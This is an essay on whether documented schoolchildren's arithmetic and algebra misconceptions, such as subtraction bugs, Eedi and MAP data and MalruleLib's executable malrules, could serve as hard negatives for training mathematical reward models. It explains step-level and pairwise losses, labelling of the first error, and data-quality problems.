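# Catalogued student misconceptions as hard negatives for reasoning reward models

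## Reward models and the wrong solutions they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. In mathematical reasoning, it takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score that mostly reflects how likely the solution is to be correct. Developers train it on both sound and unsound solutions. They need to choose the unsound ones, called negatives, with some care because a reward model learns little from a wrong solution that it already scores as wrong. Education researchers have spent about a century recording the wrong methods that schoolchildren use. Those records could supply negatives, but how useful they would be depends partly on how a reward model learns from wrong solutions.

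### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built both kinds from OpenAI's GPT-4. They trained the outcome model to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer. Their PRM predicted the probability that each step was correct, and they scored the solution by multiplying these probabilities to get the probability that every step was correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, which falls to 0.16 if one step drops to 0.2. Other designs combine step scores differently. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, uses the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution.

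Outcome models are trained on labels that mark a solution correct if its final answer is right, even when its reasoning is bad. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics check solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the checkers found a flawed step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K's grade-school word problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems.

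Both kinds of model have the same two uses. One is best-of-N selection, in which a language model, the generator, writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained picked a correct solution this way for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

The other use of reward models is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored solutions more frequent. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K test questions rose from 33.1% to 53.8% when training rewarded final answers, and to 63.7% when it rewarded the reasoning process. A simple program can check the final answer to many mathematics problems, so reinforcement learning does not always need a learned reward model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models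 beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned models as a supplement to such checks. They help when a correct answer is in an unexpected form, or when the outcome reveals little about where the reasoning failed.

In either use, scoring a wrong solution too high does more damage than scoring a correct one too low. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, work this out for a simplified reward model that only accepts or rejects. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the reward model accepts every correct solution but also a fraction α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N selection tends to

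p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, that is 83%, and drawing more samples will not raise it. If the reward model instead rejects some correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's mistakes affect what the generator learns. The usual objective penalizes drift from the starting model, and the best policy under it multiplies a step's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the step's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.25, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about seven.

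Existing process reward models (PRMs) often miss incorrect steps. Agrawal and colleagues report that a widely used 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM recognises 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of incorrect ones on PRMBench, a benchmark of subtle errors.

### The first error and the step-level loss

One solution in *ProcessBench* shows what a PRM has to learn. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The language model Qwen2-7B-Instruct first stated that the cosine has a period of 360°, and then correctly reduced 568° to 208°. In the third step it used the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign on the right-hand side, and got cos(−28°). It replaced this with cos 28° in the fourth step, and in the fifth it gave the answer as 28 instead of the correct 152.

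The third step is the first error, meaning the earliest step that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. The fourth step is awkward to label because it is a true statement about cosines but belongs to a line of reasoning that has already gone wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the common convention of labelling steps only up to and including the first error. The labels for this solution are then 1, 1, 0, and the last two steps get none. Lightman and colleagues had further reasons for stopping at the first error. It kept the human labelling work about the same as judging the whole solution, and it made the comparison with outcome models more straightforward, because the step labels added only the position of the mistake.

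Whether people or automatic procedures supply the labels, the usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the n labelled steps:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i, and pᵢ is the probability the PRM assigns to that step being correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. Suppose a PRM gives the three labelled cosine steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They contribute 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20 to the sum, so the third step, the only wrong one, accounts for nearly four fifths of the loss. If the PRM had given that step 0.05, the step would have contributed 0.05, and training on it would have changed almost nothing.

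At test time, the PRM marks the earliest step whose probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, as the first error. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it would have missed the false cosine rule.

The convention also makes negatives scarce, because a flawed solution supplies exactly one negative step, however many good steps come before it. In PRM800K, the large set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, Agrawal and colleagues counted 73.1% of steps but only 14.2% of solutions as correct. They think this imbalance partly explains why reward models overrate wrong steps.

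### The pairwise loss and hard negatives

Many reward models learn from pairs instead. Each training example then consists of a better and a worse answer to the same problem, with scores r⁺ and r⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, takes the probability that the first beats the second to be σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. Writing m for the margin r⁺ − r⁻, the loss for one pair is

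L = −log σ(m),

and because the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L = −(1 − σ(m)) ∇m.

The factor 1 − σ(m) determines how much a pair counts. When the reward model scores the two solutions equally, the margin is 0 and the factor is 0.5. At a margin of 2 the factor is 0.12, and at a margin of 6 it is about 0.0025, so about 200 such pairs move the model as much as one tied pair, other things equal. Large numbers of easy negatives therefore add computation but change the model very little. If the model scores the wrong solution higher by 2, the factor rises to 0.88. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining, since training automatically concentrates on the pairs that the model cannot yet separate.

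A hard negative is a wrong solution or step that a given reward model scores close to, or above, a correct one. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a step that sets up most of a calculation properly and then makes a small arithmetic slip at the end. The process reward model (PRM) scores this step 0.80 and the correct step 0.85, so it ranks them correctly, but by a small margin. The step-level loss would push the 0.80 strongly towards zero, and they think this risks suppressing the good reasoning that the two steps share. The pairwise loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

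Hardness in this sense depends on both the wrong solution and the reward model. The same solution can have a margin of 6 for one reward model and 0 for another, or 0 early in training and 6 later on. Finding the hard negatives in a list of errors therefore requires running the reward model on them, however subtle the errors look to a teacher.

Lightman and colleagues did something close to this when they chose which solutions to send to their human labellers. They picked "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had an incorrect final answer but were rated highly by their best current PRM, and they retrained the PRM several times during the process. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the labellers, they estimated that this selection made each labelled solution about 2.6 times as useful as uniform sampling did. This is decent evidence that the choice of negatives matters,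 at least for errors that a model produced itself.

Harder negatives are not always better, however, because the gradient also depends on ∇m, which tends to be small when the reward model represents the two solutions in nearly the same way. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that such pairs get weak updates even when the model ranks them wrongly. In RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the smallest gradients on average. Rescaling the loss to correct for this brought gains of more than 5% in the reasoning category. This matters for student errors because a solution with a single faulty rule will often look very much like its correct counterpart.

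Very hard pairs can also make training unstable. Agrawal and colleagues discarded every pair in which the PRM already scored the wrong step higher, and presented the rest from easy to hard. (Their scores run from 0 to 1, so the factor stays between 0.27 and 0.73 and falls off much more gently than in the example above.) With this curriculum, the pairwise loss and many added hard negatives, their PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Adding data under the ordinary step-level loss only reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 67.0%, so hard negatives seem to need a loss that can make use of them.

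### Scoring the search for first errors

To test a PRM on its own, without a generator, Zheng and colleagues give it 3,400 solutions and ask for the position of the first error, or for the verdict that there is none. They compute two accuracies. On flawed solutions the PRM must name the exact step, so raising the alarm at the wrong place earns nothing. On correct solutions it must raise no alarm. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

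F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that scores 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones has an F1 score of 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72%, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. The difference is much larger when the two accuracies are far apart, and a model that approves every solution scores zero. On the GSM8K portion, the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed all the correct solutions but located the error in 15.5% of the flawed ones, which gives an ordinary average of about 58% and an F1 score of 26.8%. A PRM called Skywork-PRM-7B scored 61.8% on flawed solutions and 82.9% on correct ones, for an F1 score of 70.8%.

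### Slips, misconceptions and malrules

The false cosine rule could have been a one-off mistake by Qwen2-7B-Instruct or one it makes regularly. One solution isn't enough to tell which, and education researchers face the same difficulty with children. Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, describes slips as sporadic, careless mistakes that both experts and novices make and easily correct. For example, a pupil who copies 408 as 406 and then subtracts correctly has made a slip.

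A misconception is a stable wrong belief or procedure that produces the same kind of error across problems. In a school competition that Olivier cites, 29% of pupils picked 0.532 as the largest of five decimals that included 0.62. Many children who answer this way treat decimals as whole numbers, and 532 is bigger than 62. The belief persists partly because it gives the right answer whenever two decimals have the same number of decimal places. In those cases, a reward model that learns from final answers alone would count the faulty reasoning as sound.

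A malrule is a misconception stated precisely enough to carry out step by step. For example, the rule "when the top digit is too small, add ten to it and leave the next column alone" gives 124 for 408 − 384, where the correct answer is 24. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, called such rules bugs and attributed one to a pupil only if it reproduced the pupil's answers on an entire test, including the digits of the wrong ones. Malrules are procedures, so a computer can execute them, and *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) provides a collection of documented ones in executable form.

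Errors of this kind might supply the negatives for training and testing reward models in mathematics, but there are other sources. Language models can write out misconceptions on request, and they also make errors of their own while trying to solve problems correctly. Developers can also introduce errors into correct solutions or search for wrong solutions that a reward model accepts.

These sources can be compared on coverage, difficulty and robustness. Coverage is how closely a source's errors match those in the solutions a reward model will have to judge. Difficulty matters because errors that current reward models already score far below correct work will barely affect training. Robustness is whether a reward model trained on one source also gets better at catching errors from others. No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on catalogued misconceptions and compared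 it with models trained on the alternatives, so most of the evidence on all three is indirect and comes from studies with other aims.

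## What the catalogues of student errors contain

Teachers have long collected pupils' wrong methods, but descriptions precise enough for a computer to reproduce those methods date from the 1970s. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher believed for much of a school year that the pupil's arithmetic was random. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, the pupil consistently wrote the carry digit and forgot the units digit, so 87 + 93 came out as 11 and 923 + 481 as 114. For a word problem that required 2,975 + 1,828, the pupil set up the right sum on scrap paper and answered 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that the pupil could not do word problems either.

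In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published BUGGY, a computer system that treats a systematic error as a small edit to a correct procedure. For example, one edit to subtraction omits the step that changes a zero to a nine when borrowing across it. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) shows that such an edit predicts which problems a pupil will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be. A pupil with this bug will answer 98 instead of 188 to 305 − 117, but will get 315 − 117 right.

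Burton then wrote DEBUGGY, a program that searches for the set of bugs that best reproduces a pupil's answers to a whole test. Researchers used it to document 76 bugs in subtraction. Similar studies found 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

### How pupils come to make these errors

Brown and VanLehn's repair theory tries to explain why pupils make these errors and not others, which a list of bugs does not do. In this theory, a pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure eventually reaches an impasse, a step that seems impossible to carry out, and improvises with a simple all-purpose tactic.

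The same gap in knowledge can produce different bugs. For example, pupils who have not learned to borrow can get 425 − 283, which equals 142, wrong in three ways. They run into trouble in the tens column, which requires taking 8 from 2. One pupil might subtract the smaller digit from the larger and get 262. Another might reason that taking 8 from 2 leaves nothing and write 202. A third might give up after the units column and leave the answer at 2.

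The theory must also avoid predicting errors that no child would make, so Brown and VanLehn assume that pupils reject a repair if the result looks wrong to them, for example because it leaves a blank in the middle of the answer. This rule correctly excludes a procedure that experts thought too absurd to occur, but it also excludes a bug that real pupils have, in which they skip the difficult column and write 2 and 2 with a gap between them.

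Other bugs seem to come from textbook examples. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost column, so for 365 − 109 they answer 166 instead of 256. VanLehn points out that every subtraction curriculum he knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the leftmost column is also the column next to the units. Pupils who generalize from those examples cannot tell whether to borrow from the leftmost column or the adjacent one.

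Marilyn Matz's account of errors in high-school algebra, also from 1980, gives a larger role to such overgeneralization. In her view, pupils extend a rule that has worked before to problems where it fails. Someone who has solved (x − 3)(x − 4) = 0 by setting each factor to 0 may solve (x − 5)(x − 7) = 3 by setting each factor to 3. Pupils also apply an operation to each part of an expression separately, as if this were always valid. Two of the rules that Chen and colleagues encoded in MalruleLib, √(a² + b²) = a + b and f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), fit this pattern.

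### How much of pupils' work the bugs account for

Repair theory generated 21 of the 89 subtraction bugs that researchers had observed by the end of 1979. Brown and VanLehn could have roughly doubled this number by adding nine conditions that trigger a repair, but they declined because they had picked the conditions to fit the data. VanLehn's later model, which learned subtraction from simulated lessons before taking the test, generated 25 of 76 observed bugs and 24 that nobody had observed. Deriving the likely errors in a new topic from theory alone would therefore probably miss most of them.

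The observed bugs account for only part of what pupils get wrong. VanLehn ran DEBUGGY on 1,147 subtraction tests and found no errors in 10% and only slips in 21%. DEBUGGY matched 33% to a bug or set of bugs and could not explain the remaining 37%, mostly because those pupils made too many slips in addition to any systematic errors. Catalogued bugs accounted for 36% of the tests with at least one error. Human analysts left only 8% unexplained in a subset of 134 tests with extra matched problems.

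A few bugs were common, but most were rare. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger was the sole diagnosis on 103 of the 375 tests with bugs. The rule from the previous section that gives 124 for 408 − 384 was the sole diagnosis on 10. DEBUGGY found 134 different combinations, 99 of which occurred only once.

Even this catalogue was incomplete. VanLehn and two other analysts had gone through the tests by hand and were confident they had missed few if any bugs. He then added 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's database to describe his model's output. Six of these turned up in the pupils' tests, two of them seven times each.

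The bugs were also less stable than the usual definition of a misconception implies. In one experiment, 67 pupils took two matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Only three had bugs that stayed the same, apart from slips. Another 12 got stuck at the same points on both days but often improvised differently, which repair theory had predicted before anyone saw it in the data. Another 13 had sticking points on one test that were absent from the other. Most of the rest knew the correct method and made only slips.

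Chen and colleagues, by contrast, describe misconceptions as remarkably stable. They cite evidence that pupils' understanding of fractions in middle school predicts their mathematical achievement years later, but this could hold even if the specific wrong procedure changed from day to day. Brown and VanLehn did find pupils who kept the same bug for several months, so both stable and changing errors occur.

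A reward model judges one solution at a time, so it matters little whether the same pupil would repeat the error tomorrow. The instability of pupils' errors does affect how realistic the negatives are. A program that applies one malrule flawlessly to every problem produces much tidier work than these pupils did, because they mixed bugs with slips and changed tactics partway through.

### Larger collections with less of the working

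Recent collections are much larger and cover more of the curriculum. Eedi, a British mathematics learning platform, uses multiple-choice questions in which each distractor matches a misconception. Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* describes 12,000 questions with 36,000 tagged distractors and more than 4 million pupil responses. One question on mental subtraction has a distractor for pupils who always take the smaller number from the larger, one for those who add instead, and one for those who fail to rename the tens. The first misconception also appears in Eedi's questions on decimals and on division in standard form, so one tag can link wrong answers across different problems.

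Eedi records the option a pupil chose in these responses. A pupil who chose a tagged distractor may have held the misconception, guessed, or made a slip that led to the same option. ASSISTments, another large educational dataset, has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues note that it logs pupils' interactions but not their solutions.

For some questions, Eedi also asked pupils to explain their choice. Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Math Misconceptions*, used these explanations to build the MAP dataset, which has 52,463 explanations for 15 questions. For the question 2/3 × 5, for example, 23% of explanations showed the belief that both parts of the fraction should be multiplied by 5, which gives 10/15, equal to the original 2/3. Across all the questions, 41% of explanations were correct and 27%, or roughly 14,000, contained evidence of a possible misconception.

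These explanations are more informative than a chosen option, but they aren't full solutions. When selecting questions, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues counted any explanation of at least five English words, and a pupil can easily leave out the working in one that short. Some error codes also describe unfinished work, such as failing to simplify a fraction. Every step in such an answer can be true, leaving a process reward model (PRM) with no first error to find.

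*A Benchmark for Math Misconceptions*, by Otero, Druga and Lan, is much smaller but covers more misconceptions than the 15 MAP questions. It lists 55 misconceptions and common errors in middle-school algebra, with 220 diagnostic examples. The examples come from earlier peer-reviewed studies, so the benchmark summarizes the research literature more than it samples pupils' work. With about four examples per misconception, it is too small to train a reward model by itself, but it could serve as a list of errors to generate.

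### Who assigned the labels

The labels in MAP are the best documented. Three experts in mathematical cognition wrote a scoring rubric for each question, listing two to four errors to look for. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) reports that 15 trained annotators with experience as mathematics tutors then applied the rubrics. Two annotators independently coded 24% of the explanations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues dropped one question on which agreement was weak.

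That is good agreement for judgements about short texts by children, but it leaves a fair number of doubtful labels. The winners of a public competition to predict the MAP labels considered it critical to repeat validation with different random seeds because the labels were noisy. Over 1,850 teams took part, and the best models scored above 0.948 on a measure that gives full marks when a model's first guess is right and partial marks when its second or third is. However, the training and test data used the same 15 questions. The scores show that models can learn to recognise known errors on known questions, and The Learning Agency itself recommends testing them on new questions.

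Eedi's labels are harder to assess. The account of its 12,000 questions describes every distractor as already mapped to a misconception. But Eedi's *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights*, about an earlier competition, says the company had no labels linking distractors to misconceptions and calls manual tagging slow and inconsistent. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, and neither reports how often taggers agreed. Entrants in the competition had to match distractors to descriptions of misconceptions, many of which did not appear in the training data. The winning team trained on about 1,800 real examples and 10,000 synthetic ones.

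Otero and colleagues asked five middle-school mathematics educators about the misconceptions in their list, and most recognised them from their own pupils. This is some evidence that the errors are real, though five people are too few to establish how common each one is.

DEBUGGY checked each diagnosis against the pupil's answers, so its diagnoses did not depend on a reader's judgement in the same way. That kind of check is harder to apply to a free-text explanation.

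### Student data that students did not write

Some datasets that researchers describe as student work contain text from language models. In MathDial, a 2023 collection of tutoring dialogues, the teachers are real people, but GPT-3.5 generated the student solutions they respond to. Later datasets for locating the first error in a solution reuse these solutions, so results on them are evidence about how well models detect another model's errors. A developer who treats these as student errors could count the same kind of evidence twice, once as student data and once as model data.

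Pupils wrote 38,095 of the explanations in MAP, and the language model CoEdIT-XL produced the other 14,368 by paraphrasing them. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues added a random spelling mistake to half of the paraphrases, put half in lower case, and adjusted the model until an expert could no longer tell real and synthetic explanations apart. The paraphrases still express pupils' ideas, so the synthetic text is much less of a problem than in MathDial. But they add new wording rather than new mathematical errors, and a test set of genuine student writing would need to exclude them.

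Eedi released its distractors without any reasoning, so the team that won its competition had the language model Claude write a short student rationale for each one. Those rationales may well be plausible, but none is based on a pupil's actual working.

### What a reward model would still need

None of these catalogues contains student solutions split into steps, with the first error marked and a correct solution alongside for pairwise training. They also don't cover olympiad-level problems.

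The Learning Agency describes the MAP data as open and public but does not name a licence, and Eedi does not mention one for its tagged questions. A developer would have to settle the licence terms before training a commercial reward model on either. A second labelled set, with more than 60,000 responses to questions from the US national assessment NAEP, remains unpublished because the responsible federal institute lacks the staff to approve its release.

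| What a reward model needs | Subtraction bugs | Eedi | MAP | Otero and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real student work | 1,147 tests | Over 4 million responses | 38,095 explanations, plus 14,368 paraphrases | Examples drawn from published studies |
| Steps with the first error marked | Only if a program runs the bug | No, only the option chosen | No, one code for each explanation | No, examples of each misconception |
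| Varied problems | Multi-digit subtraction only | 12,000 questions | 15 questions | 220 examples, all in algebra |
| Reliable labels | Bugs checked against pupils' answers | No agreement figure | Kappa of 0.70 to 0.90 | Feedback from five educators |
| Suitable level | Elementary school | Primary and secondary school | Ages 9 to 14 | Middle school |

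## The case for running documented student errors as programs

Running malrules as programs would supply full wrong solutions in which the developer knows where the error is, along with correct solutions to set beside them. The catalogues in the previous section lack both. MalruleLib, which works this way, contains 101 malrules and 498 problem templates. Chen and colleagues released it in January 2026 and trace it to 67 sources in education research.

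MalruleLib was built to model students, not to train reward models. In its main test, a language model sees one wrong solution and must predict how the same student would answer another problem, as a good tutor often can. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) used MalruleLib problems to test and train simulated students, which should give up a misconception only when a teacher's feedback addresses it. Using the same material as negatives for a reward model extends this work.

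### How the library generates solutions

Each malrule is a small package of Python code with four components. A problem generator holds the templates, which are problems with blanks for the numbers. One algorithm solves the problem correctly and another solves it with the faulty procedure, and both write out their steps. Unit tests check whether the code behaves as intended.

The two algorithms work on the same numbers, so every wrong solution comes with a correct solution to the same problem. The templates for one malrule can look quite different from each other. For the rule √(a² + b²) = a + b, one template asks for the value of a function that contains a square root, and another asks how far you are from your starting point after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The malrule gives 11 blocks, and the correct distance is about 8.54.

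Like the subtraction bugs in the previous section, a malrule gives wrong answers to only some problems, so the generator restricts the numbers it can choose. For borrowing errors, it builds the two numbers digit by digit and makes the top digit smaller than the bottom one in the column where the borrowing should happen.

The malrules range from elementary arithmetic to early high-school algebra. Just over half concern numbers and operations, more than a third concern algebra, and about a dozen cover geometry, measurement and statistics. About 63% of the templates use abstract notation, and the rest involve contexts such as money or distance. Chen and colleagues estimate, by counting the numbers that satisfy the constraints, that the library can generate over a million distinct problems.

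### From a trace to step labels

One template for the square-root malrule asks for the value of f(x) = √(x² + 25) at x = 8. The correct answer is √89, or about 9.43. With one move per line, the malrule's solution is:

1. √(x² + 25) = √x² + √25
2. √x² + √25 = x + 5
3. 8 + 5 = 13

Line 1 is false, so it is the first error. Lines 2 and 3 are true at x = 8, but they help answer the problem only if line 1 is also true. MalruleLib's own trace leaves line 1 implicit and starts at √x² + √25 = x + 5, so its first error is a true equation that does not follow from the problem.

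The subtraction 408 − 384 is harder to label. Here the malrule borrows without reducing the column it borrowed from:

1. 8 − 4 = 4
2. 10 − 8 = 2
3. 4 − 3 = 1
4. The digits 1, 2 and 4 make 124.

The tens column requires taking 8 from 0, so line 2 correctly borrows one of the 4 hundreds, leaving 3. Line 3 still starts from 4, which makes it the first error. The correct solution has 3 − 3 = 0 at this point and arrives at 24. Every line is true when read alone, so a script that checked each one with a calculator would find nothing wrong. A process reward model (PRM) can catch the error only by keeping track of the borrowed hundred.

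The position of this error also depends on the layout. If the correct algorithm gave the reduction its own line ("4 hundreds become 3"), the two solutions would diverge at the line that the malrule leaves out, before 4 − 3 = 1. A developer knows which malrule produced each trace but still has to decide which line to mark. Having the malrule program flag the line as it writes it is probably the most reliable method, since the programmer knows where the two procedures differ.

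The convention described earlier gives no labels to the lines after a first error, and the dataset in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) omits those lines.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each prefix, from the problem up to a given step, and marks it wrong if it includes the error. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), a parser finds a model's first mistake and gives that step and all later ones a negative label. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) makes an exception for later steps that correct the mistake or start a sound new approach, but malrule traces contain no such steps.

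*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, has a finer rule for steps that follow an error. Such a step counts as correct if it only restates the current position, and as incorrect if it uses the error to get closer to an answer. Under this rule, line 3 of the square-root trace is incorrect, while line 2 could be labelled either correct or incorrect.

The table compares the labels that three simple policies would give the two traces. A 1 marks a correct line, a 0 marks a wrong one, and a dash means no label.

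| Policy | √(x² + 25), lines 1 to 3 | 408 − 384, lines 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the first error | 0, –, – | 1, 1, 0, – |
| Mark every later line wrong | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Judge each line by itself | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Stopping at the first error seems best for malrule traces. Marking 8 + 5 = 13 as wrong would give correct arithmetic a negative label, and judging each line by itself would pass the entire subtraction.

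Even so, most of the labels would be positive. Suppose the correct solutions take three lines for the square root and four for the subtraction. The two pairs then yield nine positive labels and two negative ones. The positive share is 82%, even larger than the share Agrawal and colleagues counted in PRM800K. To lower that share, a developer could leave out some of the correct solutions or run several malrules on the same problem.

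This imbalance affects pairwise training less, because it can compare 4 − 3 = 1 directly with 3 − 3 = 0 after the same two lines. MalruleLib provides these closely matched steps without extra work, but such similar pairs may also produce the weak updates that Xie and colleagues observed.

### What malrule programs could offer a reward model

In theory, the case for using these errors as hard negatives is strong. Real pupils make them, and the developer knows which false rule caused each one and where it enters the solution. The rest of the solution is consistent with that rule, so a reward model can't rely on later contradictions to find the error. Generating new examples takes almost no effort, and each comes with a correct counterpart.

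The closest evidence that program-made labels can train a useful PRM comes from formal logic. Monte Carlo roll-outs, a common automatic labelling method, judge a step by having a language model continue from it several times and counting how often the continuations succeed. This takes many model calls, and the labels are noisy. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) instead used formal verification tools to label the steps of logic problems and theorem proofs. PRMs trained on these labels also got better at judging informal reasoning. Exact labels from a narrow domain can be useful outside it, though that study did not use student errors.

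The written steps also appear to matter. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built MalAlgoLib, a related library of 20 misconceptions about linear equations, and trained three language models to reproduce them. When trained on full traces of ten misconceptions at once, the models reproduced them more accurately as the number of examples of each rose from 100 to 800, and they remained good at solving problems correctly. When trained only on final answers, they stayed below 30% accuracy on the misconceptions regardless of the amount of data. Final answers do not show where an error entered, so a reward model, which has to recognise errors rather than reproduce them, would also have trouble locating a faulty step from wrong answers alone.

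The same experiments support using correct solutions. Models trained on a single misconception began using it on problems where it did not apply. Adding correct examples, in some cases only a quarter as many as the wrong ones, largely fixed this.

A reward model could similarly overgeneralize and reject any step that splits a square root, including the valid √(4 × 9) = √4 × √9. MalruleLib's matched solutions only partly protect against this, because they answer the same problem as the malrule, where splitting the root is invalid. A developer would also want problems where a similar-looking step is valid.

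### How well the sources support the malrules

Chen and colleagues say that all 101 malrules trace to documented research, but their tables list sources for only 88. The 13 without an entry include halving a number to find its square root and assuming that a line's y-intercept is always positive. These may well be real errors, but the tables do not show who observed them. The tables name only 54 distinct works, and the total reaches 67 only if you count repeated entries for the same work separately.

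Some malrules also match their cited sources only loosely. The source for the square-root malrule is a 2002 study of secondary-school pupils' improper use of linear reasoning, a much broader habit. The subtraction malrules have more specific sources, but they too can differ from the errors researchers recorded. Researchers used the name "always borrow left" for pupils who borrow from the leftmost column, while MalruleLib's malrule of that name describes pupils who borrow from the column to the left even when they do not need to.

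A few malrules overlap, so there are somewhat fewer than 101 distinct errors. Two entries describe always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and a general malrule about distributing powers and roots over addition covers the same errors as two narrower ones.

These problems don't defeat the approach, since most of the malrules have a source. But showing that some pupils make an error doesn't establish how often they make it. Most of the bugs in VanLehn's subtraction tests were rare, and Liu and colleagues cite a 1990 study that found heavily skewed frequencies even within a single school. A generator that samples every malrule equally would produce rare errors far more often than pupils do. Its output could be useful for training, but would give a poor estimate of how often a reward model misses the errors pupils usually make.

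### Mistakes in the generated data

The first error is known only if the constraints and programs work properly. In one published example, the malrule |a + b| = |a| + |b| is applied to |x − 2| at x = 10 and gives 10 − 2 = 8, which is correct. A PRM trained to reject that step would penalize an equation that is true for these numbers.

Malrules seem to produce the correct answer only rarely. Do and colleagues kept 4,871 of 4,991 MalruleLib problems. They removed problems where the malrule's answer matched the correct one, problems whose malrule was missing from the library's list, and categories with too few misconceptions. The dropped word-problem category has 12 templates with about ten problems each, so it could account for nearly all of the 120 removals.

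Comparing final answers would not find every fault, however. Another example, about a phone bill, leads to the equation 5x + 29 = 114. The malrule adds 29 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, which gives 5x = 143. The trace then gives x = 28, although 143 ÷ 5 is 28.6. This second error is harmless if the labels stop at the first error. In a word problem about speed, a vehicle has gone 18 miles after 15 hours but only 5 miles after 19 hours. A faulty template can repeat its mistake in thousands of generated problems, so all 498 templates are worth checking by hand.

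### Student writing, model reasoning and program output

MalruleLib's traces may follow a child's logic, but they read like a program's log. In one problem, Maria has $0.61, Tom has $0.214, and the question is whether Maria has more money. The malrule treats longer decimals as larger, so its trace lists two decimal places for the first number and three for the second, then the comparison 3 > 2, then Tom as the answer.

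The traces look even less like the reasoning of current language models. *Beyond the First Error* notes that models often reflect on and correct earlier steps in long solutions. A malrule program never does this, so a PRM trained only on its traces would get no examples of abandoned false starts or successfully repaired errors.

A reward model has to recognise the mathematical mistake in whatever style the generator uses, so its negatives don't need to sound like children, as they would in student modelling. The move from formal logic to ordinary language in the verification study suggests that a large difference in style need not prevent transfer. A developer could also ask a language model to expand the terse traces into fuller solutions, but would have to check that the rewriting had not corrected the error.

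### Where the error falls

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training objective as predicting the position of the first error. A solution with T steps allows T + 1 possible predictions, one for each step and one for no error. If malrules tend to put the error in the same place, a PRM can learn that position instead of the mathematics.

Suppose half the solutions are correct and the rest contain an error that is equally likely to be at any of the T steps. Before reading a solution, the uncertainty about the answer is

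H = 1 + ½ log₂ T bits,

which is 2 bits for a four-step solution. If the error always falls on the same step, only 1 bit remains, namely whether there is an error at all. A consistent difference in style between the two algorithms could give that away as well, so a fair test would have to control for such cues.

The square-root malrule has this problem because its error always comes on the first line. The borrowing malrule's error can come on different lines. In 408 − 384 the first error is on line 3, but in 561 − 526 the units column needs the borrowing, so the error comes on line 2, where the malrule computes 6 − 2 = 4 instead of 5 − 2 = 3. Longer numbers would allow more positions.

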